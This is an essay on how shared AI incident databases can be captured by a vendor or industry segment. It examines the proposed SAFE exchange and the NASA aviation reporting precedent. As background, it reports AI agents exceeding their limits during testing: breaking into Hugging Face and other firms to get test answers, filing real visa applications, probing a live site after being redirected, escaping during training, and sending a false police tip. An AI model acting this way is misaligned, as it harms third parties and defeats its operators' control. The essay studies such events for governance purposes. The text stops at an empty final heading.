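# Neutral governance of shared AI incident databases

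## What a shared AI incident database is and how one party can come to control it

A shared AI incident database collects reports of AI failures and close calls from many organisations, so that analysts can find recurring problems and tell everyone who runs similar systems. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have had such collections for many years. AI has a handful of public ones. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which the researcher Sean McGregor began in late 2018 and the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs.

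These public databases depend mostly on outsiders. Their editors filter and publish submissions from the public, and most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). Companies mostly stay away because a plaintiff can demand in court what they write down about harm their products did, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would pool their own records, but eight years later they largely have not.

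A database that held the companies' own accounts would contain far more, but it would be harder to check. Outsiders could not compare its published conclusions with the confidential reports behind them, as they can compare an entry in a public catalogue with its public sources. They would have to trust the host, the organisation that holds the reports and employs the staff who analyse them. The danger is that the host is captured, meaning that one of the parties it ought to serve impartially comes to control its decisions.

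### Incident, near miss, vulnerability, finding

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case without evident harm. Anthropic was testing a model whose task was to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The event is still an incident because the model's task covered only the practice copy.

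A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Typically, an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) tries to get past a barrier and the barrier holds. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says he expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because breaches make headlines while failed attempts never get published.

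It is not always clear whether an event is an incident or a near miss. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which agents being tested by the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for benchmark answers that did not exist. Nobody was harmed, so the event was a near miss if an incident requires harm. But the agents twice returned to the live site after Trajectory had redirected them to a local copy, so it was an incident if the definition includes breaches of the limits set for an agent.

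A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that exists before anyone exploits it and may never lead to an event. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and OpenAI (2026) reported the flaw to that company. The flaw was the vulnerability, and what the agents did with it was the incident. Software vulnerabilities have an established process for fixing them, in which the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue gives each one an identifier and the vendor issues a patch. Krell argues that when an agent uses access it should never have had, there may be no patch to issue and no identifier to assign.

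A finding is a conclusion that analysts draw from one or more reports, such as a recurring control failure or a recommendation. In McGregor's example, *The Guardian* relied on his database's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud, in which criminals use AI to imitate real people, had reached "industrial scale". No single report could have shown that; someone had to decide which cases belonged together and how many made a pattern. A company with something at stake would therefore care more about the findings than about any one entry.

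### The disclosures of July 2026

This was a fairly specialised concern until the summer of 2026. AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public, from 9 to 13 July, according to dates that Fortune (2026) took from the company's account. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, and that it did not know which model was behind it.

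On 21 July OpenAI said that the agents were its own and had sought the answers to an internal test of hacking ability they were taking. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach five days earlier, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had confirmed its role to Hugging Face only that week.

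Anthropic then checked its own records. It began the review on 23 July, had found three cases by the next day and told the affected organisations on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic published the cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a test. The earliest case dated from April, so Anthropic had held the record of it for about three months.

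The public learned of these events when the companies chose to speak. Reporting laws already existed, but California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another. On 4 August an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) to fill that gap.

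### One report, from submission to publication

If a shared database had existed that July and had received a report of the Hugging Face intrusion, the report would have passed through five steps. At each step, a person with the right authority could have helped one firm.

Submission rules determine who may report and what they must report. If the database accepts reports only from developers about their own models, it excludes Hugging Face's account and holds only the one OpenAI writes, whenever OpenAI writes it. A reporting threshold can also keep incidents out, so a developer whose failures fall just below it has none on record.

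Even the starting point of a reporting deadline matters. On 18 July one of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. If a deadline runs from the day of detection, a company that monitors its models poorly can easily meet it. Voluntary reporting has a related flaw. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic found its three July cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. A developer that reviewed nothing would have had nothing to submit and would have ranked best by number of incidents.

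Custody determines who can read the reports. According to Hoefer, a candid report may contain exactly what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. A competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer would learn a great deal from that. The host also decides whom to warn and in what order. If a host's analysts were on loan from one vendor, that vendor could learn of a weakness in its own products, or in a rival's, days before anyone else.

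Classification assigns the report to a category, and the Hugging Face case shows that different bodies can classify the same incident very differently. California's officials placed it below their threshold. The automated monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, labelled it an "AI incident" in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) because it had disrupted critical infrastructure, though the OECD warns that such labels are not its official view. In October, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, released a voluntary guide called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, and the intrusion appears to fit that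 definition.

A footnote in the same guide covers agents that misbehave because an attacker hid instructions in the material they were reading (prompt injection). The agencies treat such an action as instructed, so they do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. This is sensible because an agent that is tricked and an agent that oversteps unprompted need different remedies. Still, a vendor whose products mostly fail by being tricked would look better in a table of control incidents than a vendor whose models mostly fail on their own. A co-founder of the security firm Mitiga objects to the exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and his firm has an interest too, because it sells protection to the potential victims.

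The official categories are also unfinished. In May, NIST staff members Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed in *AI Incident Management* to separate attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause. NIST is considering revising its main incident guidance along those lines, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

The analyst decides which cause to record, and there are several in the Hugging Face report. The models had pursued a narrow goal to extremes, OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test, and its containment had failed. The other company's software had a previously unknown flaw, and Hugging Face's own data processing had let the agents in. All of these are true, so the analyst's choice determines which company gets the most attention. The analyst could also stress or omit Hugging Face's statement that commercial models' safety guardrails had blocked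 its forensic work, and that it had finished the work with an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour, but outside assessors also have to choose what to stress.

The last step is publication, which involves deciding whether the finding comes out, when, and whom it names. The totals also depend on who is counting. The Mitiga co-founder writes that four large developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, but by his own tally the real number is more than 80. A host that publishes only what the companies confirm will report a total close to 30.

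A party can also gain control from outside this chain, through the board or through funding. A board that appoints the host's director, adopts the definitions and approves the budget can bias every step without changing any reports. Funding can have the same effect less visibly, because staff who know which sponsor pays their salaries can favour it without being told to. In January 2026 the software company Trustible became lead member of the AI Incident Database's first group of corporate sponsors. It promised to have no role in editorial decisions or in how the editors evaluate incidents (Trustible, 2026). That is the right promise, and nothing suggests that Trustible has broken it. But Trustible made the promise in its own press release, it builds the database's content into a product that it sells, and the promise doesn't cover what would happen if it stopped sponsoring the database.

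### One vendor, or a whole segment

Control by a single vendor is the easiest kind of capture to spot, because outsiders can name the company that funds the host, lends it staff or holds a veto. A rule that caps any one firm's seats or funding can address much of this.

Control by an industry segment is harder to see. A segment is a group of firms with a common commercial interest, such as chip makers, security vendors, open-weight developers or proprietary developers (those that keep their models on their own or licensed servers and sell access). Its members may compete fiercely and still gain from the same finding. After July 2026, for example, open-weight developers stood to gain from a finding that defenders need models they can run themselves, and proprietary developers from a finding that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If most of a board comes from one segment,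 the findings will lean toward that segment's interests even if members don't coordinate and each votes honestly. A rule of one seat per company doesn't prevent this, because five chip makers can still hold one seat each.

SAFE's draft principles bar any single vendor from controlling the findings, which covers the first danger. They also call for governance that represents the whole AI ecosystem. How well that covers the second danger depends on how seats and votes are divided.

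### What neutrality requires

A neutral database treats an event the same way no matter who owns the AI system. One can test this by hiding the owner's name and asking whether that would change any decision about accepting the report, categorizing it, naming the cause, or choosing when to publish.

The July events were close to a real instance of this test. Between 16 and 21 July, Hugging Face did not know whether the agents ran on a proprietary model whose safeguards somebody had broken or on an unrestricted open-weight one, so an analyst who classified the intrusion on 17 July could not have known which segment the result would embarrass. When OpenAI came forward, some new facts were relevant to the analysis, such as the deliberate lowering of safeguards for a test, but OpenAI's name was not. Equal treatment can still lead to unequal advice, because OpenAI was able to deactivate and lock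 away the unreleased model involved, which no developer can do with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Neutrality is different from independence from government, though people often confuse the two. The standard model of a trusted incident system in the United States is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA, a government agency, runs for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Wei and Heim say NASA is trusted because it does not regulate airlines. A private host can be independent of government and still be controlled in practice by its largest funder. Governments do have their own interests, and Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might reflect badly on them. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force put a senior official of the Department of War in charge of designing the process for developers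 to report incidents to the federal government. That settles who receives the reports, but not whether two developers with the same incident would get the same response.

A long and varied membership list does not make a database neutral. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that by 4 August the alliance behind SAFE had more than 120 members, including BlackRock, Visa, Intel and Adobe. Five companies led the drafting: Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face, which was the victim in the case that prompted the effort. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Every intrusion disclosed that July involved a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so an exchange with that membership would have judged companies that had no vote in it.

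## The SAFE proposal for an AI incident exchange

SAFE is so far only a proposal. On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects for companies that often compete, published a draft as a request for comments. Engineers use such documents to collect objections before adopting a standard. Anyone could object or suggest new wording on GitHub, a site for storing and editing shared files.

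The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes an exchange in which members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would warn affected organisations, look for recurring control failures, and recommend defences. The foundation cites NASA's aviation reporting system as an example and says SAFE would focus on shared learning rather than blame or enforcement.

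### Who wrote the draft

Nvidia, Red Hat, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face led the drafting, and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance also contributed. Nvidia had launched the Alliance with roughly two dozen members on 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The draft appeared eight days after the launch.

Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use, Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products, Red Hat sells and supports open-source software, and Hugging Face distributes open-weight models. None of them makes most of its money from a proprietary model. Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face gain when more companies run open models on their own machines, and Cisco and CrowdStrike gain when companies spend more on guarding AI agents.

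In a post that also describes its part in the draft, Red Hat wrote, apparently about the July intrusion, that the trouble came from proprietary models, "systems we are told to trust as inherently safe", and that open-weight models were critical to resolving it. This view has some support, since Hugging Face finished its forensic work with an open-weight model after the guardrails of commercial models got in the way. But a proprietary developer could reasonably wonder whether Red Hat's staff would review such a case impartially.

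The drafters are also less independent than the list of names suggests. IBM owns Red Hat and is also a member of the Alliance. Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face, and Open Source For You's *Nvidia Hands Over the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation* already described Hugging Face as part of Nvidia. A rule against control by a single vendor would have to count each corporate group as one vendor, or Nvidia could have two voices where its rivals had one.

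### What members would have to report

Under the proposal described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report events in which an AI system gets into or exploits a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the probing is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. Events would be reportable regardless of intent, even if a belief that the target was only a simulation helps to explain them.

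The draft evidently responds to the summer's events. In Anthropic's cases, a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. A company in that position could easily dismiss the incident as a laboratory accident, but the draft would still require it to report. Read literally, the rule on intent also covers an agent that an attacker has tricked with hidden instructions. The October guide from NIST, NSA and CISA does not count such trickery as the primary cause of a control incident, so SAFE's totals could differ from the US government's even if both received the same reports.

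Other recent events fit the list less well. The agents that returned to Epoch AI's live website after Trajectory Labs had redirected them would probably qualify, because Trajectory knew by then that they should not be there. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed might not, since the model used a form on a public website and did not break into anything. The false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police falls outside every category that Axios lists, although it misled a public authority. SAFE would therefore hold a much narrower collection than the AI Incident Database, which also includes deepfake fraud and other harms unrelated to hacking.

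Some security specialists think the scope is too narrow even for security. Brandon James Allen, head of cyber defence at the security firm Mitiga, argues in the firm's *SAFE Explained* that it should cover more than harm to third parties, because most AI activity takes place inside a company's own systems. He adds that an incident is sometimes an AI's failure to act. Mitiga sells tools that monitor those systems, so it would benefit commercially from a wider scope.

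Allen's point also matters for neutrality. Many Alliance members, such as BlackRock and Visa, use AI agents rather than build the most advanced models. Axios' list doesn't clearly require a report if a bank's agent deletes the bank's own records, but a developer must file one if an agent breaks out of its hacking test and into another company. The list therefore puts a greater reporting burden on firms that test hacking ability, and the best-known of those firms had no part in writing it.

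Only organisations that joined SAFE would have these duties. Nobody has described an enforcement arm, and Mitiga calls the scheme voluntary and non-punitive. The strongest sanction would presumably be expulsion, which would also end the expelled company's reports. If SAFE had existed in July with its present membership, Hugging Face could have reported the break-in as the victim, but OpenAI, which held the logs of what its agents had done, would have had no duty to share them.

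### The deadlines

Axios and Cybersecurity Dive between them give the following timetable.

| Deadline | What the member does | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organisations | Those organisations |
| 72 hours | Tells customers of a "credible" data exposure | Customers |
| Four business days | Submits an initial report | SAFE, in confidence |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report | The public |
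| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs | Axios does not specify |

The duty to publish at the 30-day step is conditional. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and Axios that it applies "when appropriate". The member also writes the public report itself. For the first month or longer, the only public account of an incident could therefore come from the company responsible, whose lawyers could argue for delay.

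Anthropic's July disclosures show how the timetable might work in practice. Anthropic had found its three cases by Friday 24 July and told the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. Counting from 24 July, the four-business-day deadline would have fallen on 30 July, the 30-day deadline on 23 August and the 90-day deadline on 22 October. Anthropic published its public report at the end of July, more than three weeks before the 30-day deadline. If that deadline were counted from the earliest intrusion, in April, the report would have been two to three months late.

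Neither outlet reports which event starts the deadline, and companies often discover incidents gradually. Justin Philip Flores, a reader of the website CircleID, described a case at Alibaba in which a cloud firewall caught an agent that had escaped during training. The team at first assumed it was an ordinary security incident and traced it to its own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records. The deadline in such a case could run from the firewall alert, the first suspicion or the final confirmation, and a company that wanted more time would choose the last.

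Ariel Parnes, Mitiga's co-founder and chief operating officer, has a broader worry about deadlines. He distinguishes learning regimes, in which engineers share enough detail for others to avoid the same failure, from disclosure regimes, in which companies share the minimum the law requires. His example of a disclosure regime is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule that listed companies must disclose serious cyber incidents within four business days. Parnes thinks SAFE can work only as a learning regime. The draft has elements of both. A member that files a confidential report in the first week may have to publish one within the month, so its lawyers would have good reason to read the confidential version first.

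### Evidence, review and recommendations

Members would have to preserve detailed evidence from an incident, including the prompts, the record of the agent's steps and tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials the agent used. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* also lists the versions of the model and its safeguards, third-party dependencies, human approvals and a complete timeline. Few companies may be able to supply all this. Parnes suggests that security leaders ask how much of this evidence they could produce if an agent had gone rogue in their systems yesterday.

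Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the programme follows NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. He compared an agent's harness, the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its actions, to an aircraft's flight recorder. This conflates two aviation institutions. Pilots voluntarily report to NASA, mostly about mistakes and near misses. Flight recorders provide evidence for accident investigators, who in the United States work for the National Transportation Safety Board and can compel an airline to hand over evidence. SAFE would ask for the kind of evidence that accident investigators use, but would rely on members to provide it voluntarily.

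The analysts would then review the whole system around the model. The Linux Foundation lists models, safeguards, tools, runtime environments (the software in which an agent runs), monitoring, human operations and dependencies on suppliers. According to THE Journal, the analysts would also check whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tooling partner had invalidated a control that the operator relied on.

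Requiring the analyst to write something about every part of the system is probably the draft's best protection against bias. The July intrusion had causes at three companies, and under this rule an analyst can't easily leave out a cause that would embarrass a friend. The analyst can still decide which cause comes first in the summary, and most readers will remember that one.

THE Journal lists recommendations that SAFE might make for agents that reach real systems by accident: blocking outgoing network connections by default, giving the agent a list of permitted targets, having someone independent check the isolation, monitoring actions in real time, and stopping the agent automatically when its permitted scope is uncertain. SAFE could also publish tests, detection rules and model configurations that other companies could use directly. This advice seems sound, but it is also advice to buy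 or install the kinds of product that Alliance members make. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia was contributing a program that restricts what an agent can see and do, Palo Alto Networks two agent-security tools, and Uber a system that reconstructs an agent's actions.

Many of these contributions are open source, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, since companies also sell services and hardware around free software. According to SiliconANGLE, SAFE would base its recommendations on incident evidence rather than vendor guidance. For outsiders to check this, SAFE would have to publish enough of the evidence to show why it recommended one control over another. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, has asked how anyone would validate the code that members contribute, given that open-source projects rely largely on volunteers.

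### The neutrality clauses

The Linux Foundation describes SAFE's governance in only a few lines. SAFE should "operate neutrally so that no single vendor or industry segment controls its findings", with independent governance that represents stakeholders from across the AI ecosystem. Its processes "are intended to apply equally to both open and proprietary AI systems". Governments and standards bodies could take part, but only as "non-controlling observers".

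The clause rightly names industry segments as well as vendors, but it protects only the findings. A vendor that lent analysts to SAFE or paid most of SAFE's budget could claim, with some justification, that it did not control any finding.

The clause on equal treatment is ambiguous. Cybersecurity Dive takes it to mean that members would have to report incidents with both commercial and open-source systems. The Linux Foundation's wording refers to processes, so it would also cover how analysts classify cases and what they recommend.

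Equal treatment will be harder to believe because SAFE is a project of an organisation with a declared position. The front page of the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, carries the heading "Open models, weights, and harnesses are foundational to secure AI" and invites new members to help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators. A group with that view can still run a fair incident exchange, provided that the people who classify incidents do not answer to the people who campaign for open models. Neither the Alliance nor the foundation has announced such a separation.

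The observer clause keeps regulators from steering the exchange. That should reassure companies that are afraid to report incidents to a regulator, but it also leaves the decisions mainly to industry. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former official of the United Nations Development Programme, criticises this in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He points out that NASA is not the regulator and is also a public body with no commercial stake in the reports it receives. He writes that SAFE's draft does not give that role to a public institution and does not mention an international one.

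Accascina does not want governments to have a veto or see confidential reports. He wants public-interest bodies such as the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union to help design the categories, data formats and tests, and to distribute the lessons once SAFE has removed the names. He also argues that a company should be able to correct errors in a finding about itself but should not be the sole judge of whether publication is safe. The Linux Foundation's announcement leaves open who would decide, saying only that SAFE could publish its guidance "where appropriate".

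### What the proposal leaves open

The announcement does not specify the number of board seats or the voting rule. It does not explain how SAFE would sort companies into segments, when a member would have to withdraw from a case, who would pay the staff, or how a company could appeal a finding. *Flight recorders without immunity*, published in the newsletter of the AI company TinyFish, similarly lists a governance structure among the things SAFE lacks, along with an independent holder for the data and any legal protection for those who report.

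Without these rules, nobody can tell whether SAFE is keeping its neutrality promise. If chip makers held four of ten seats and cloud providers held three, a segment's control over the findings would depend on whether decisions needed a simple majority or two thirds. It would also depend on whether Amazon, which designs chips and rents out computing, counted as a chip maker or a cloud provider. The July intrusion would have raised the question of withdrawal immediately, because Hugging Face was the victim, its data processing was one of the causes, and it helped to write the rules.

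It would be unfair to expect all of this in a first draft, and a request for comments is the right place to point out the gaps. But the gaps may remain after the comment period. Accascina expects the categories, working methods and relationships of trust to be fixed by the end of SAFE's pilot phase, because the early members will have built them around their own needs. His precedent is ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses. It grew out of a US government process in 1998 to which Accascina contributed, and the United States did not finish handing over its oversight until 2016. Accascina thinks the mistake was to assume that international legitimacy could easily come later. He writes that committing to wide participation takes one sentence now and much more effort once the system is running.

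### From Nvidia to the Linux Foundation

Nvidia still led the Alliance at the time of the draft. The Linux Foundation had joined at the July launch to provide neutral ground for competitors, but its statement that month, *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*, referred to "NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance". The foundation took over on 2 September. According to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*, Nvidia stepped back so that a single vendor would no longer steer the group.

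The move to the Linux Foundation answers the most obvious objection to SAFE, that the world's largest chip maker was running an inquiry into other companies' failures, but it does not settle how much influence Nvidia keeps. The foundation's neutrality in any one project depends largely on that project's charter. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* reports that the charter of another foundation project, the Agent Name Service, bars any company from holding half or more of the steering seats after the first election. Neither THE Journal nor Techzine mentions a comparable limit for the Alliance. Nvidia and the other drafters had also chosen the reportable events and the deadlines before the move.

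The foundation did gain control over membership. In October Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told an open-source conference in Prague that the foundation was vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds of companies", according to Tech.eu. He added that one might not want some organisations in the group. The concern is reasonable, because an exchange full of confidential reports about weaknesses would attract spies and criminals. But whoever vets applicants also decides, over time, how many members each segment has. A neutral exchange would need to publish its grounds for rejecting an applicant.

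### The missing developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were still absent in October, though Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, which also build models, had joined. When someone in Prague asked about OpenAI, Weatherford said that a number of big companies had not signed up, then described the queue without saying whether OpenAI was in it.

The reason seems more likely to be the design of SAFE than hostility to the Linux Foundation or to open models. As members, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would report their own failures to an exchange that their competitors had designed. All three back Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, alongside Nvidia, Cisco and Red Hat, but its members coordinate repairs to critical open-source software that everyone shares. OpenAI, Google and Meta have also released open-weight models, and TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Google signed the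 open letter in support of open-source AI from which the Alliance grew. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

### Will rivals share?

The same difficulty applies to companies that have joined. In Prague, Weatherford was asked whether the Alliance was only a symbolic gesture whose members would keep their information to themselves in a race for the AI market. He conceded that market pressures would always lead somebody to ask whether sharing was best for their own company, but said the Alliance's success depended on its participants and pointed to how many there were. Julien Soriano, a deputy security chief at Nvidia, had been more confident in August, when he told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share.

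The list of more than 100 members shows interest in the Alliance, but it is weak evidence that companies will hand over damaging records, because joining brings publicity and requires little until the reporting duties take effect. The Alliance is also relying on security teams' existing habit of sharing threat intelligence. That intelligence mostly concerns what attackers do, so a company can share it without admitting to much, whereas a SAFE report would often describe what the company's own agent did to somebody else.

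The legal risk that keeps companies away from the public databases would also remain. SAFE offers no safe harbour (protection from liability for those who report), and TinyFish quotes the draft: "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish concludes that the evidence members preserved for everyone else's benefit would be exposed too. Flores, the CircleID reader, doubts that lawmakers would grant AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get, particularly after the summer's escapes. He also notes that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray without waiting for the pilot's report, whereas nobody outside an AI company has a comparable view of its agents.

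Accascina replied to Flores that, at a basic level, SAFE would offer a common system of record where none now exists. That is a fair reason to set up the exchange, but the record would still be incomplete. Members with good monitoring and honest managers would report their own failures, while others could read the lessons and contribute little.

The proposal had made little progress by the autumn. The Alliance's website still listed SAFE as its current request for comments and linked to the draft. Neither the website nor Tech.eu's account of Weatherford's remarks mentions a revised text, a pilot or a company reporting under the rules.

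## Who holds the reports

The host sees every report unedited, hires the analysts, and can lose, leak or quietly ignore evidence. The members of an exchange would see only the findings, so they would have trouble noticing if it did. TinyFish pointed out that SAFE's draft provides no independent holder for the data.

Aviation is a useful comparison because the United States tried two hosts for the same purpose within about a year.

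### From the regulator to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *ASRS*, a defence of the reporting system that followed, recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots told their company's internal reporting programme, which warned other United pilots, but there was no way to warn TWA's.

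The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules and punishes people who break them, started its own reporting scheme within five months. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), anyone could mail a form to an FAA office in Washington. The form had a box for requesting anonymity, which the FAA promised only as far as the law allowed. If anybody involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved, except in cases such as crimes, accidents and gross negligence.

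Most aviation organisations opposed the scheme despite this generous offer. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People who had supplied information for it believed the FAA had manipulated or omitted the data. The new scheme also asked pilots to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences.

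The FAA then asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports instead. NASA was already studying human error in aviation, and it had no power to punish pilots or airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first three months (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*). Over 99 percent of the usable reports identified the reporter, so reporters evidently trusted NASA with their names.

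This is fairly good evidence that the host mattered, because the waiver had barely changed. The comparison is imperfect, though, because NASA promised stronger confidentiality than the FAA had, and the FAA won the support of the main aviation organisations before the launch by agreeing to changes. According to Eisenbraun, two of these changes were to leave airline names and the make and model of aircraft out of the database.

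Those omissions protected airlines and manufacturers more than pilots, and would have made it harder to see that one type of aircraft had more trouble than others. The restriction on aircraft types does not seem to have lasted, since NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists a search NASA did for the FAA, looking for reports of faults in a Boeing 737 system. An AI exchange should expect a similar request at its launch, from developers who do not want their models named.

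### What happens to a report

Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who criticised SAFE on CircleID, once filed an ASRS report after another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to remain clear of restricted airspace. He thought the controller had cleared him to enter, and he flew through a corner of it. Nothing serious happened, but the same confusion could have killed someone on a busier day.

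Today a reporter fills in a form online or on paper, with their name and contact details on a strip at the top. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and look for urgent hazards. If the report describes an accident, NASA forwards it with the reporter's name attached to the accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board and to the FAA. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it, also with the name attached, to the Justice Department and the FAA.

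With any other report, an analyst may phone the reporter to fill in gaps. NASA then deletes any details that could identify the people involved and returns the date-stamped strip as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose which to code in detail. Only those enter the public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

A host cannot leak a document that it no longer has. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current version of its rules, states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA benefits from making this claim, but pilots steadily submit reports, which suggests that they believe it.

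The disadvantage is that nobody can later check an analyst's work against the original report or find out what the public database left out. *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports either. The analysts therefore have a good deal of discretion. This is probably acceptable in aviation because NASA gains nothing by hiding a report about an airline.

It still matters who reads the reports. When William Reynard directed the system, a contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, processed most of them. NASA does not let analysts, researchers or managers hold continuing jobs with the FAA, airlines or similar organisations. An AI host that hired contractors would need to apply the same rule to them, or its own neutrality would mean little.

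NASA also cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, but it has sent more than 8,150 alerts to those who can. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an active one. Billings and colleagues report that in the first three months, the FAA and others responded to 108 of 130 alerts and acted, or promised to act, on 70.

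### The pilot's protection

Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* distinguishes two kinds of immunity. Use immunity prevents the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Transactional immunity spares the reporter a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, such as a controller.

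Transactional immunity is limited. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the day when he or she knew or should have known about it.

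Under the original, broader waiver, one timely report protected everyone involved. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending this "blanket immunity", as he called it, because he thought it got in the way of enforcement. The early figures are little evidence of that. In the first three months the FAA asked NASA 169 times whether somebody had reported an incident, and NASA had a report on file only 16 times. Aviation groups objected strongly to Bond's plan, and the two sides settled on a narrower waiver. Reynard thinks the original would eventually have brought down the programme.

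NASA stayed out of that argument, since it had no penalties to waive. Its independence gave it control over the reports but not over the incentive to submit them. The FAA also pays for most of the system. A neutral host for AI reports would be in a similar position if its reporters relied on a regulator's promise.

### How many reports, and from whom

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports a total of more than 2.3 million and says that monthly intake now generally exceeds 10,000. It also gives 8,846 for February 2026, so the 10,000 figure may be slightly high.

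Pilots filed 69 percent of the February reports and air traffic controllers only 3 percent. In a 1976 sample, controllers and their colleagues filed 34 percent. Controllers now have a separate safety programme with its own terms on penalties, which probably explains much of the fall. The number of reports from a group depends on its reasons to file as well as the hazards it meets. NASA cautions that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events.

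### What carries over to AI

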